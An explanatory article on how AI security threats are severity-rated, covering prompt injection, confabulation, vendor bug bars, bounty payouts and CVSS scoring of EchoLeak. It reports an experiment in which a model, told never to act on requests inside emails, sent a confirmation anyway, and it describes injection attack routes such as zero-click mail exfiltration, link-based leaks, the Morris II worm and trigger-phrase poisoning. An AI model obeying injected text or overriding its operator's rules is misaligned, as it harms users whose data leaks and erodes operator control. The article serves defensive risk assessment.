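# How the severity of AI security threats is rated, and what the ratings rest on

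## What does it mean to rate the severity of an AI threat?

Security teams rate software flaws by severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical, so that engineers know what to fix first. Companies now build products on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, so these teams also have to rate failures that older software did not have. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and an assistant that processes the page may follow it. A model can also misstate a deadline or invent a court ruling without any attacker being involved. A rating can come from a table published by a vendor, a numerical system such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10, or a vote among experts.

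These compact grades omit a lot of information. A team that learns only that a threat is "critical" does not know how often it occurs or whether it can affect their product.

### Prompt injection

The input to a language model is its prompt. In a commercial product, the prompt usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and material from elsewhere, such as a document or a web page. Prompt injection is text in the prompt that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a catalogue of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious text into the system. In an indirect one, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in material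 that the system is likely to retrieve. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a candidate applying through a recruiting tool that scores CVs, who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

In SQL injection, a similar-looking problem in databases, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database cannot run the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), whoever wrote each part, and computes the next token from all of them. Developers label parts of the prompt, such as the user's words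 or a tool's output, and train models to respect the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

The labels that mark where a text came from only partly determine how a model treats it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label surrounded a piece of text. They used the same texts under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When they applied the classifiers to ordinary conversation, the wording of a text affected the result more than its label did. Text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as a user's request, even when it was labelled as the output of a tool.

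*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's outputs to measure how well it separates instructions from data. The test gives a model a task, such as judging the sentiment of a paragraph, and inserts an unrelated question with a telltale answer, such as "What is a group of crows called?" If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question instead of analysing it as text. Each question appears once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the data, where it should not. The separation score is the percentage of questions answered as instructions that the model does not also answer when they appear in the data. A model that answers 80 questions as instructions, and still answers 60 of those as data, scores 20/80, or 25%. On a set of 9,160 such cases, none of the models tested achieved high separation.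 Rewording the prompts or fine-tuning the models either helped little or made the models less useful.

Those were the models of 2024, and researchers have since tried to build the separation in. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the vectors representing data, so that the same word enters the model differently as data than as an instruction. Its separation scores improved even without special safety training. Perfect prevention is another matter. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that no mechanism working only inside the usual shared design can guarantee it. Part of the proof concerns the best possible guesser, one that sees an internal representation and has to name its origin, trusted or untrusted. If both origins are equally common, the guesser's error rate is

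½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations, and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. Common words like "you" and "write" occur in both kinds of text and have the same input vector in both, so TV stays below 1 and some error always remains.

The result has limits that matter for ratings. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in the model's deeper layers rather than derive it. They also exempt designs that enforce separation by construction, such as those in which an outside program decides which tool calls to allow. And the theorem is about whether safety can be guaranteed, not how often attacks succeed, so a system that nobody can prove safe may still withstand nearly every attack.

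### Confabulation

Confabulation, better known as hallucination, can occur without an attacker. NIST uses the word for cases in which AI systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content in response to prompts", and includes output that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. It happens because models produce text that approximates the statistical patterns of their training data, and text can fit those patterns but still be false. It causes harm when someone believes the false output and acts on it, such as when a doctor relies on a false summary of a patient's records and prescribes the wrong treatment.

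This can be called a threat even though there is no attacker. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual for federal agencies, lists human error and failing hardware or software as sources of threats, alongside hostile attacks. Without an attacker, a team can estimate frequency by checking a few hundred summaries and counting the mistakes. To estimate the frequency of attacks, assessors following the guide consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, which are hard to observe and shift as defences improve.

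### A mail assistant in three versions

Three versions of a mail assistant built on a language model can help illustrate severity ratings. The summary-only version summarizes each incoming message for its owner. The search version can also search the rest of the mailbox. The sending version can do both and also send mail without being asked.

Every version processes text from strangers, so anyone who knows the address can attempt an indirect injection, but what the attacker could gain differs greatly between versions. *The Framing Gap* (2026) lists three conditions that together make a data leak possible: the model can access confidential information, it processes untrusted content, and it can act on the outside world.

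In the summary-only version, a hostile message can distort its own summary, perhaps by making a fraudulent invoice look approved. That can cost money, but the model can't read other mail or send any. In the version with search, an injected instruction can bring confidential messages into the text the model is processing, but the attacker still needs a way to get them out. The version that can send mail provides one, and the attack becomes zero-click, meaning that it can succeed without the owner doing anything. The attack can also spread. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which a malicious email entered the database behind an AI mail assistant. The assistant then wrote further emails containing the same malicious text along with sensitive information.

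A model's ability to send email is dangerous even when nobody means harm. Zverev and colleagues simulated a mail client in which a model was instructed never to act on requests inside emails. They asked it to summarise a friendly note about a team-building event. The note included a request for confirmation, and the model sent one.

Confabulation also affects every version. A wrong date in a summary is equally wrong in each, but the version that can send mail can also send that date to a client.

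### From severity to priority

Severity is how bad the consequences are if a threat succeeds; some schemes also include how easily an attacker can exploit it. Likelihood is the probability that the threat succeeds against a given system in a given period. NIST's guide derives likelihood from two estimates, the chance that somebody attempts the attack (or that the accident happens) and the chance that harm results. A laboratory test in which researchers launch every attack themselves can inform only the second estimate. Risk combines severity with likelihood. Exposure is how open a system is to a threat. An organisation without a database has no exposure to SQL injection, and the summary-only assistant has no exposure to an outsider stealing old mail. Priority is a threat's place in the order of work, once a team has weighed all of this against the cost of a fix.

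With invented numbers, suppose a firm runs the sending version. An injection that leaks a client's contracts would cost $400,000, and the firm puts the chance at 1% a year. Wrong dates in summaries cost $2,000 each time somebody misses a deadline, which happens ten times a year. The expected yearly losses are:

- contract leak: 0.01 × $400,000 = $4,000
- wrong dates: 10 × $2,000 = $20,000

The leak is 200 times as severe per event, but the date errors carry five times the risk. The firm should still deal with the leak first if switching off unasked sending costs $1,000 and removes nearly all of the leak risk, while a date checker costs $15,000 a year and saves only $10,000 by catching half the errors.

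The comparison depends on the 1% probability assigned to the leak. At 5% the two risks are equal, and above that the leak is larger. Few firms could justify choosing one figure over the other. Ranking by expected loss also equates one $400,000 disaster with 200 missed deadlines, but the disaster is worse for a firm it would bankrupt.

Official documents do not always keep these terms apart. In a footnote, NIST's guide describes the severity of a vulnerability as the relative importance of fixing it, which is closer to priority, and then ties severity to the harm an exploit could do. The CVSS version 3.1 *User Guide* separates the terms more strictly, saying that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-standing clearing house for software flaws, argues in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*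 that severity is the wrong goal. It says organisations should instead decide directly what to do, and it expects their decisions to differ, since an aviation company and a maker of word processors have different priorities.

### Critical for which system?

"Prompt injection is critical" rates a threat class, a general kind of failure, and severity can vary widely within a class. The same hostile message might earn a low or medium label against the summary-only version of the mail assistant and a critical one against the version that can send mail. David C gives the general rule that where a model can call tools, the impact of an injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. That worst case depends on the tools, so the name of the attack is not enough to determine it.

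A finding is narrower, covering one reported flaw in one system, such as "a message with hidden text makes the sending version forward invoices". Its route and result are definite, so a team can reproduce and grade it. But the grade doesn't cover the whole deployed system, with its other flaws, its safeguards and its users' mail. If one tester finds that an injected message can make the search version pull up old contracts, and another finds that its summaries can display links that pass information to outside websites, each finding might look moderate alone, but together they amount to a leak. NIST's guide recommends analysing sets of vulnerabilities together because some become exploitable only after an attacker has used others.

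Teams therefore have to examine the system before they rate the severity of a threat to it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, warns that the model "is not the system" and has teams ask what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges. A rating for a whole class of threats still helps teams decide what to look for, but it is not enough reason for the owner of the summary-only assistant to stop other work.

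### Levels give an order, not distances

Severity grades cannot meaningfully be added up, because they form an ordinal scale. High is worse than medium, and critical is worse than high, but the scale does not define how much worse. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) draws on a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, under which an ordinal scale supports only comparisons of rank. Comparing differences requires an interval scale, such as temperature, and comparing ratios requires a ratio scale, such as weight or probability.

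Comparing products by average severity can give different results depending on the numbers assigned to the levels. For example, one product might have a critical finding and two low ones, and another a high finding and two medium ones. If low, medium, high and critical count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the totals are 6 and 7, so the second product looks worse. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the totals are 10 and 8, so the first looks worse. Both numberings keep the levels in order, and the labels give no reason to prefer either.

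Multiplying a severity rank by a likelihood rank has the same defect, and so do tables that combine the two without visible arithmetic. Krisper repeats an example, graded under a US military standard, in which one fuel leak loses an ounce five times an hour and another loses ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but the severity of losing one ounce is rated negligible, so the one-ounce leak is rated a medium risk and the ten-pound leak a high one. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other. The wrong dates in the mail assistant's summaries could be overlooked in the same way.

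Krisper concludes that organisations should give up such tables and estimate real quantities, with ranges for what they do not know. CERT/CC instead avoids numbers altogether. It argues that numbers help most where data exist and people agree on how to measure, and that the handling of software flaws meets neither condition. The mail assistant example partly supports both views. Dollar figures exposed a risk that severity labels would have hidden, but the ranking then depended on a guessed percentage. A team that keeps using labels can follow NIST's advice to define every level with examples and record the reason for each rating. Otherwise, experts who rely on their own experience may rate the same flaw quite differently.

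## How do companies grade a reported flaw in an AI product?

A company that receives a report of a flaw first tries to reproduce it, then decides how serious it is. Some companies publish the table they use for this, informally called a bug bar, which matches kinds of flaw and their consequences to severity levels. Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (*Hunting for AI Bug Bounty*, 2024) that a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, first needs a clear definition of bugs. Without one, the researcher and the company have no common terms for arguing about severity. For prompt injection, Paverd advised looking at what an attacker can do with it, and above all whether it can harm other users.

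### Prompt injection in Microsoft's table

Microsoft's current table, *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, has four levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. The company's security team uses the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. For prompt injection, the table has three outcomes:

- **Critical:** the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything.
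- **Important:** the attacker can do the same things, but the user has to click at least once.
- **No separate level:** the attacker can only influence or manipulate the output.

The same outcomes apply to input perturbation, where an attacker slightly changes a valid input so that the model gets it wrong, as when an image classifier mislabels an altered photo. The severity level therefore doesn't depend on the attacker's technique.

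The missing level for manipulated output is awkward, because manipulating output is the mildest result of an injection and probably the easiest to achieve. It seems more likely that Microsoft leaves it ungraded and decides case by case than that it shares the Important level listed just above it. Microsoft says that security impact determines the severity of these flaws, and a distorted summary hardly has the same impact as the theft of somebody's mail. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer AI assistant, also excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Yet it offers $250 to $1,000 for Moderate "inference manipulation", the heading that covers injection and perturbation, although no row under that heading carries a Moderate level. Some injections that only manipulate output are presumably rated Moderate.

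### Rows where the data set the level

In a second group of attacks, someone works out hidden information by querying the model normally and studying its answers. Microsoft grades these attacks by how sensitive that information is.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Highly confidential or confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
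| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | The missing part of a training record the attacker partly knows | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | Individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Input extraction | What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |
| Model theft | The model's design or weights, or enough to build a working copy | Critical | Important | Low |

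Microsoft counts any of these as a vulnerability only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy. A vague hint that a patient's record was in the training data would not qualify.

The four data classes come from Microsoft's older severity table for online services. Payment data and customer data are highly confidential, source code and business account data are confidential, and general data is business information that the company does not intend to make public. The definitions mostly concern harm to a business, so they can produce odd ratings when the harm is to an individual. Microsoft lists real-time location data as an example of general data, so under a literal reading, an attacker who reconstructed somebody's movements from a training set would have found a Moderate flaw, though the company allows exceptions.

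The online services table usually rates a flaw Critical when it involves highly confidential data and Important when the data is only confidential. The AI table merges the two classes and rates only model theft Critical. A flaw that lets an attacker recover payment records from a model's training data is therefore Important, while missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data are Critical. The lower certainty of inferred data, compared with data read from a file, could only partly justify this difference, because Microsoft counts the flaw only if the inference is sufficiently accurate.

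Microsoft's table also never counts extracting the system prompt as a vulnerability, whatever method the attacker uses. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model, and the exclusion applies even if the developer has put a password or a customer's details in it.

### Red Hat's scale and the problem of poisoning

Red Hat, an enterprise software company, rates flaws in the AI models it provides on the same four levels. Its definitions of the top two are close to Microsoft's. A flaw that lets an attacker read, change or delete other users' data, or perform a privileged action on their behalf, is Critical if no user has to do anything and Important otherwise. Red Hat also requires a Critical flaw to be easy to exploit.

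The scales differ at the lower levels. Red Hat gives a Moderate rating to denial of service, an attack that makes the model unavailable to the programs that send it requests. The Moderate level also covers stealing other users' data "from the model", which is hard to distinguish from reading other users' data, a Critical or Important flaw. Red Hat may mean data the model absorbed in training, rather than data in a system connected to it. If so, Red Hat rates this theft one level lower than Microsoft does, since Microsoft rates reconstructing confidential training data as Important.

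The Low level has a single entry, data poisoning through adversarial fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, and an attacker who controls some of those examples can teach the model to produce wrong or malicious output. Microsoft's table has no row for poisoning.

The best argument for a Low rating is that the attacker has to get bad examples into somebody's training process. That is harder than sending an email, and a person with that much access could probably do worse things. The damage is also indirect, since it happens only when somebody uses the model and relies on its output.

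Those points mostly concern how difficult the attack is, but its consequences can be serious. A denial of service normally ends when the attacker stops, whereas a poisoned model keeps behaving badly, and can affect everyone who uses it, until somebody notices and replaces it. *Security Boundaries*, a guide from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, puts training-data poisoning under a heading rated High. In its example, an attacker plants text in public training data so that a secret phrase later makes the model write harmful code, which runs in the browsers of people visiting a web page. This attack takes a different route from fine-tuning, and neither organisation publishes evidence for its rating, so the disagreement doesn't prove Red Hat wrong.

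Still, Low is a suitable starting rating only for poisoning that just degrades answers. Suppose a firm uses a poisoned model in the version of the mail assistant that can send email, and a trigger phrase in an incoming message makes it forward the owner's correspondence. The attacker then needs only to send an email. The result matches Red Hat's description of a Critical flaw, but the cause matches its description of a Low one, and Red Hat gives no rule for choosing between them. Most analysts would presumably grade the flaw by its result.

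### One injection in three versions of the mail assistant

The two tables are easier to judge when applied to the same attack. Suppose a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to find its owner's client contracts and send them to an outside address. Red Hat's scale officially covers only Red Hat's own models, so applying it here is only illustrative.

| Version of the assistant | Result of the attack | Microsoft | Red Hat |
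|---|---|---|---|
| Summary-only | A distorted summary | No separate level | No matching row |
| Search | Contract details appear in the owner's summary, but the attacker receives nothing | Probably no separate level | Probably no matching row |
| Search, with links in summaries | The attacker receives contract details if the owner clicks a link | Important | Important |
| Sending | The attacker receives the contracts without a click | Critical | Critical, if easy to exploit |

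The grades for the search version are only probable because both companies leave "privileged action" undefined in their tables. An analyst who reads the term strictly could call an injected search Critical, even though no data leaves the mailbox, because it runs with the owner's access and needs no click. An equally competent analyst who considers what the attacker gained would treat it as distorted output, which could put it at the opposite end of the scale.

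Links can affect the severity rating because a web address can carry data. The injected text can make the assistant build a link containing contract details, which go to the attacker's website if the user clicks it. If the mail program fetches such addresses automatically, as some programs do with images, the attack needs no click and the flaw becomes Critical. The model and the hostile message are the same in both cases, so the difference in rating comes only from a display setting.

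Red Hat's condition about ease of exploitation can leave the sending version of the attack without a matching level. If the injection succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an analyst may hesitate to call it easily exploited, but the Important level requires user interaction, which this attack doesn't involve. Microsoft lets its analysts weigh ease of exploitation informally, so they can lower the grade without finding another row that fits.

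A flaw's severity rating can decide whether the researcher who reported it gets paid. Microsoft included Copilot in Outlook, a commercial mail assistant, in a hacking event in February and March 2026 that paid only for Critical and Important flaws. A prompt injection that only distorted a summary would probably have earned nothing, even if the summary made a fraudulent invoice look approved.

### Why false and harmful content has no level

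An attacker causes the false invoice summary, but a model can also produce harmful content without any breach of security. Neither company assigns a severity level to that kind of content.

Microsoft lists eleven categories of content issue, including hate speech, election falsehoods and information about chemical or biological weapons. It says that "at this stage" it decides only whether an issue is in or out of scope for investigation, based partly on how detailed the response was and whether the information was available elsewhere. The category closest to confabulation, information integrity, covers false content that somebody created to deceive. Ordinary confabulation, such as a wrong date in a summary, involves no such intent, so it does not clearly belong in that category, although Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive.

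Red Hat uses the traditional aims of computer security to separate vulnerabilities from "AI safety" issues. A flaw is a vulnerability if attackers can exploit it to damage confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping it accessible to the people entitled to it). Unexpected behaviour that damages none of these and falls outside the model's documented purpose is an "AI safety" issue.

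Companies have good reasons to separate security flaws from problems with a model's content. According to besthub.dev's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, OpenAI's early bounty terms excluded model safety problems because they are not discrete bugs that an engineer can fix, and solving them often takes extensive research. A security team can fix a flaw that leaks email, for example, but it can't patch a model to stop it from inventing dates. Content is also hard to grade out of context, which is why Microsoft looks at the circumstances. The same paragraph of chemistry might be harmless to a student, or available in any library. Almost any user can also get a chatbot to produce something silly, and a team that had to assign a severity level to every such report would have less time for leaks.

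However, the argument about fixable bugs would also exclude prompt injection from severity ratings. Prompt injection is not a discrete bug and no patch removes it, but Microsoft rates some injections Critical. An engineer can fix the particular route to harm, for example by taking away the assistant's ability to send mail. Similarly, a firm can address a route to harm from confabulation by requiring a person to check dates before they go to a client.

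Companies also offer rewards for reports of content failures they care enough about. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak against its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in an earlier round. 0DIN publishes frameworks for scoring the severity of jailbreaks and the harm a flaw does to society. Content failures can therefore be graded, at least where a programme defines failure in advance. None of these schemes is aimed at false summaries given to honest users, which would be harder to define as failures because the harm depends on what the user does next.

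Sending content issues to a different team is sensible, but it causes problems when somebody sorts a combined list by severity. In the earlier example with invented figures, wrong dates carried a larger expected loss than the contract leak, but only the leak would have a level under either of these tables. A reader could easily take the missing level to mean that the problem is minor, when in fact nobody has assessed its severity.

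### What bounty programmes pay for

The amount a company pays for a report is another sign of how serious it considers the flaw, but the amount also depends on the report's quality and on how much the company wants researchers to examine that product.

Under its October 2025 terms, Google's AI bug bounty programme pays according to the kind of harm and the importance of the product. *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace among the flagship products. SecurityWeek reports that an attack that modifies a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in flagship products and up to $15,000 in standard ones. Stealing sensitive data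 earns up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in the remaining products. A victim could lose the same data in any of these products, so the tiers reflect Google's priorities more than severity.

One of OpenAI's two public programmes, its security bounty, covers conventional flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 if exceptional. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* cites OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, which would earn $51,577 including bonuses, up from $6,500. Under the early terms that besthub.dev summarises, the first severity rating follows a classification by Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme, and OpenAI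 can then adjust the reward for likelihood or impact.

Hijacking an agent by prompt injection falls under a separate safety bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March for abuse and safety risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The attacker's text must make a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful at least 50% of the time. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top payment of $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible issues submitted with suggested fixes. OpenAI may move reports between the two programmes, so some injections could end up on the higher scale.

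The 50% rule means OpenAI doesn't have to investigate flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can try again. If an injection works on 10% of messages and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten messages succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A patient attacker could therefore still have a good chance of succeeding with an attack that OpenAI's terms exclude.

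Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' products. It rates them Low (up to $500), Medium (up to $2,500), High (up to $5,000) or Severe (up to $15,000). For applications, 0DIN requires a prompt injection that leads to an unauthorised action. Reading data starts at Low to Medium, changing data at Medium to High, and running commands or code at High to Severe. The payments for applications listed in 0DIN's *Program Scope* are a little higher, with $1,000 to $5,000 for reading data.

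Microsoft rates an injection that leaks another user's mail without a click as Critical, while 0DIN would start it near the bottom of its scale if it counted the attack as reading data. But 0DIN might count it as execution, which pays $5,000 to $15,000. 0DIN lists requests to an attacker's servers and actions on third-party systems under execution, and the version of the mail assistant that sends mail arguably does both.

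| Programme | What sets the payment | An injection that leaks a user's data |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme | Kind of harm and product tier | Up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| Microsoft's Copilot programme | Severity, kind of flaw and report quality | $2,000 to $8,000, if Critical |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Severity, reproducibility and suggested fixes | Up to $7,500 |
| 0DIN, applications | Reading, writing or executing | $1,000 to $5,000 as a read |

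The Microsoft figures are for inference manipulation. A Critical flaw that lets an attacker run code earns $10,000 to $30,000 in the same programme, so the severity rating alone does not determine the award. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, and a researcher who got a leak classed as information disclosure would receive up to $12,000.

Programmes also disagree about theft of the model itself. Microsoft rates it Critical when the model is confidential, and 0DIN gives it the top rating on its scale and a price of $15,000. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google pays no more than $5,000 for it, a third of its reward for a flaw that lets an attacker steal a user's data. Extracting a system prompt is worth little in any programme. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists a price of $100 for it but marks it as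 not applicable for each model listed. The same page offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, although 0DIN's terms allow jailbreaks a starting severity of up to High.

Anthropic's public programme covers infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and directs researchers who find safety problems to a separate address. Under the policy, the company may also choose to pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation.

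In one case from before that policy, a flaw rated critical earned a small payment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic in October 2025 about a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed changes to software. An attacker could write an injection into the title of a proposed change, and the tool would publish secret access keys in a comment. Anthropic raised its rating of the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4, both critical, paid Guan $100 and updated the documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500 for a related attack on its Copilot agent. Neither company published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that scanning tools use to find known flaws, so scanners could not warn customers running an older version of Anthropic's tool.

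## Do general vulnerability scores work for attacks on language models?

Scores such as 9.3 and 9.4 usually come from CVSS, which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. An analyst rates a flaw on several metrics, such as how much access an attacker needs beforehand, and a formula combines the ratings into a score. CVSS works acceptably for flaws in language-model products when the result is an ordinary security loss, such as stolen email. It works less well when an attack succeeds only some of the time, or when the damage comes from what the model writes.

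### From eight choices to a score

FIRST released version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in November 2023, but version 3.1 was still more widely used a year later, according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024). Version 3.1 has eight metrics, and most of their values have a numerical weight.

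| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | How difficult the exploit is | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs first | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) |
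| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the exploit affects resources outside the security authority of the flawed component | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The formula first combines the three kinds of loss:

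loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

It then works out how easy the attack is:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Scope is Unchanged, the base score is

6.42 × loss + exploitability

If Scope is Changed, it is

1.08 × (7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵ + exploitability)

The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. Analysts publish the score with a vector, a short string listing the value they chose for each metric.

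A base score reflects a reasonable worst case across all of a product's customers and rests on the assumption that attackers have a working exploit. But according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, only 3 to 5% of CVEs have known exploits.

### EchoLeak, one flaw with two scores

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A social media post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* credits Aim Labs with the discovery and outlines the attack. A hostile email sits unread in an inbox until somebody asks Copilot a routine question and Copilot retrieves the email as background for its answer. Text in the email could then make Copilot disclose information to the attacker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when Microsoft published the flaw in June 2025.

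The database entry at GCVE (2025) holds a score from Microsoft and another from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. Both describe an attack over the network that is not complex, needs no privileges and involves no other user. They differ on two metrics:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
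| Availability | None | None |
| Exploitability part | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact part | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

The NVD's score is 6.42 × 0.56 + 3.887 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. Changing only Scope would raise it by 1.1 points to 8.6, and changing only Integrity would raise it by 0.7 to 8.2. Together the two changes account for the whole gap, and both are needed for a Critical rating.

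Neither organisation explains its choice in the record. Microsoft may have treated Copilot and the mail it retrieved as separate systems, and counted the injected change in Copilot's behaviour as a small loss of integrity. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) discusses an example from the CVSS specification that gives some support to the NVD's reading of Scope. In the example, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer, but Scope is Unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority. Copilot's access to a user's mail is arguably similar, though a cloud assistant and a mail server are easier to regard as separate than a program and the files on one machine.

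User Interaction is debatable too. Both scorers chose None, which is defensible because the user does nothing with the hostile email itself. But the attack doesn't work until somebody asks a question, and an analyst who chose Required for that reason would get 8.2 with Microsoft's other values and 6.5 with the NVD's. Defensible scores for EchoLeak therefore range from 6.5 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical).

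Two other Copilot leaks also differ in scope. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one with the same vector that Microsoft gave EchoLeak, which gives a score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists the other with the base values that the NVD chose for EchoLeak, which give 7.5. Microsoft labeled both Critical, so a customer who sorted by label would treat them alike, while one who sorted by CVSS score would put the first well ahead.

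### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST dropped Scope from version 4.0. Users found it confusing and hard to measure, according to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*. Analysts now rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent systems" the flaw also affects. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) includes effects on human safety in the second rating.

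For EchoLeak, an analyst would have to decide whether the stolen information belonged to Copilot or to a separate mail system. Two analysts could still disagree, but their vectors would show which system each thought had lost the information. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists EchoLeak's CVSS 4.0 score as pending.

Version 4.0 also divides User Interaction into Passive and Active. Passive covers involuntary participation, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Asking Copilot a routine question while a malicious email is in the inbox seems to fit that description better than either value in version 3.1.

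### An early test on 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tried CVSS and three other schemes on 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages five scores, each out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact, which includes financial and reputational damage. SSVC is a decision tree that outputs an action instead of a score. The researchers used three language-model systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) to generate ratings, checked the reasoning, and took the averages as the final values.

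Most of the factors barely varied across the 56 attacks. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of them, DREAD's damage score was mostly 7, 8 or 9, and 53 had a published proof of concept, which is a factor in SSVC. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing schemes are inadequate for ranking attacks on language models.

The total scores varied more than that conclusion suggests. The eight prompt injections ranged from 5.9 to 9.3 under CVSS, and the schemes did not agree on which were worst, as four of them show:

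| Prompt injection | CVSS | DREAD | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 5.9 (Medium) | 7.4 (High) | High | Immediate |
| Universal | 9.3 (Critical) | 8.0 (High) | High | Immediate |
| "Virtual" | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.2 (High) | Critical | Immediate |
| Chat history tampering | 5.9 (Medium) | 6.2 (Medium) | Medium | Defer |

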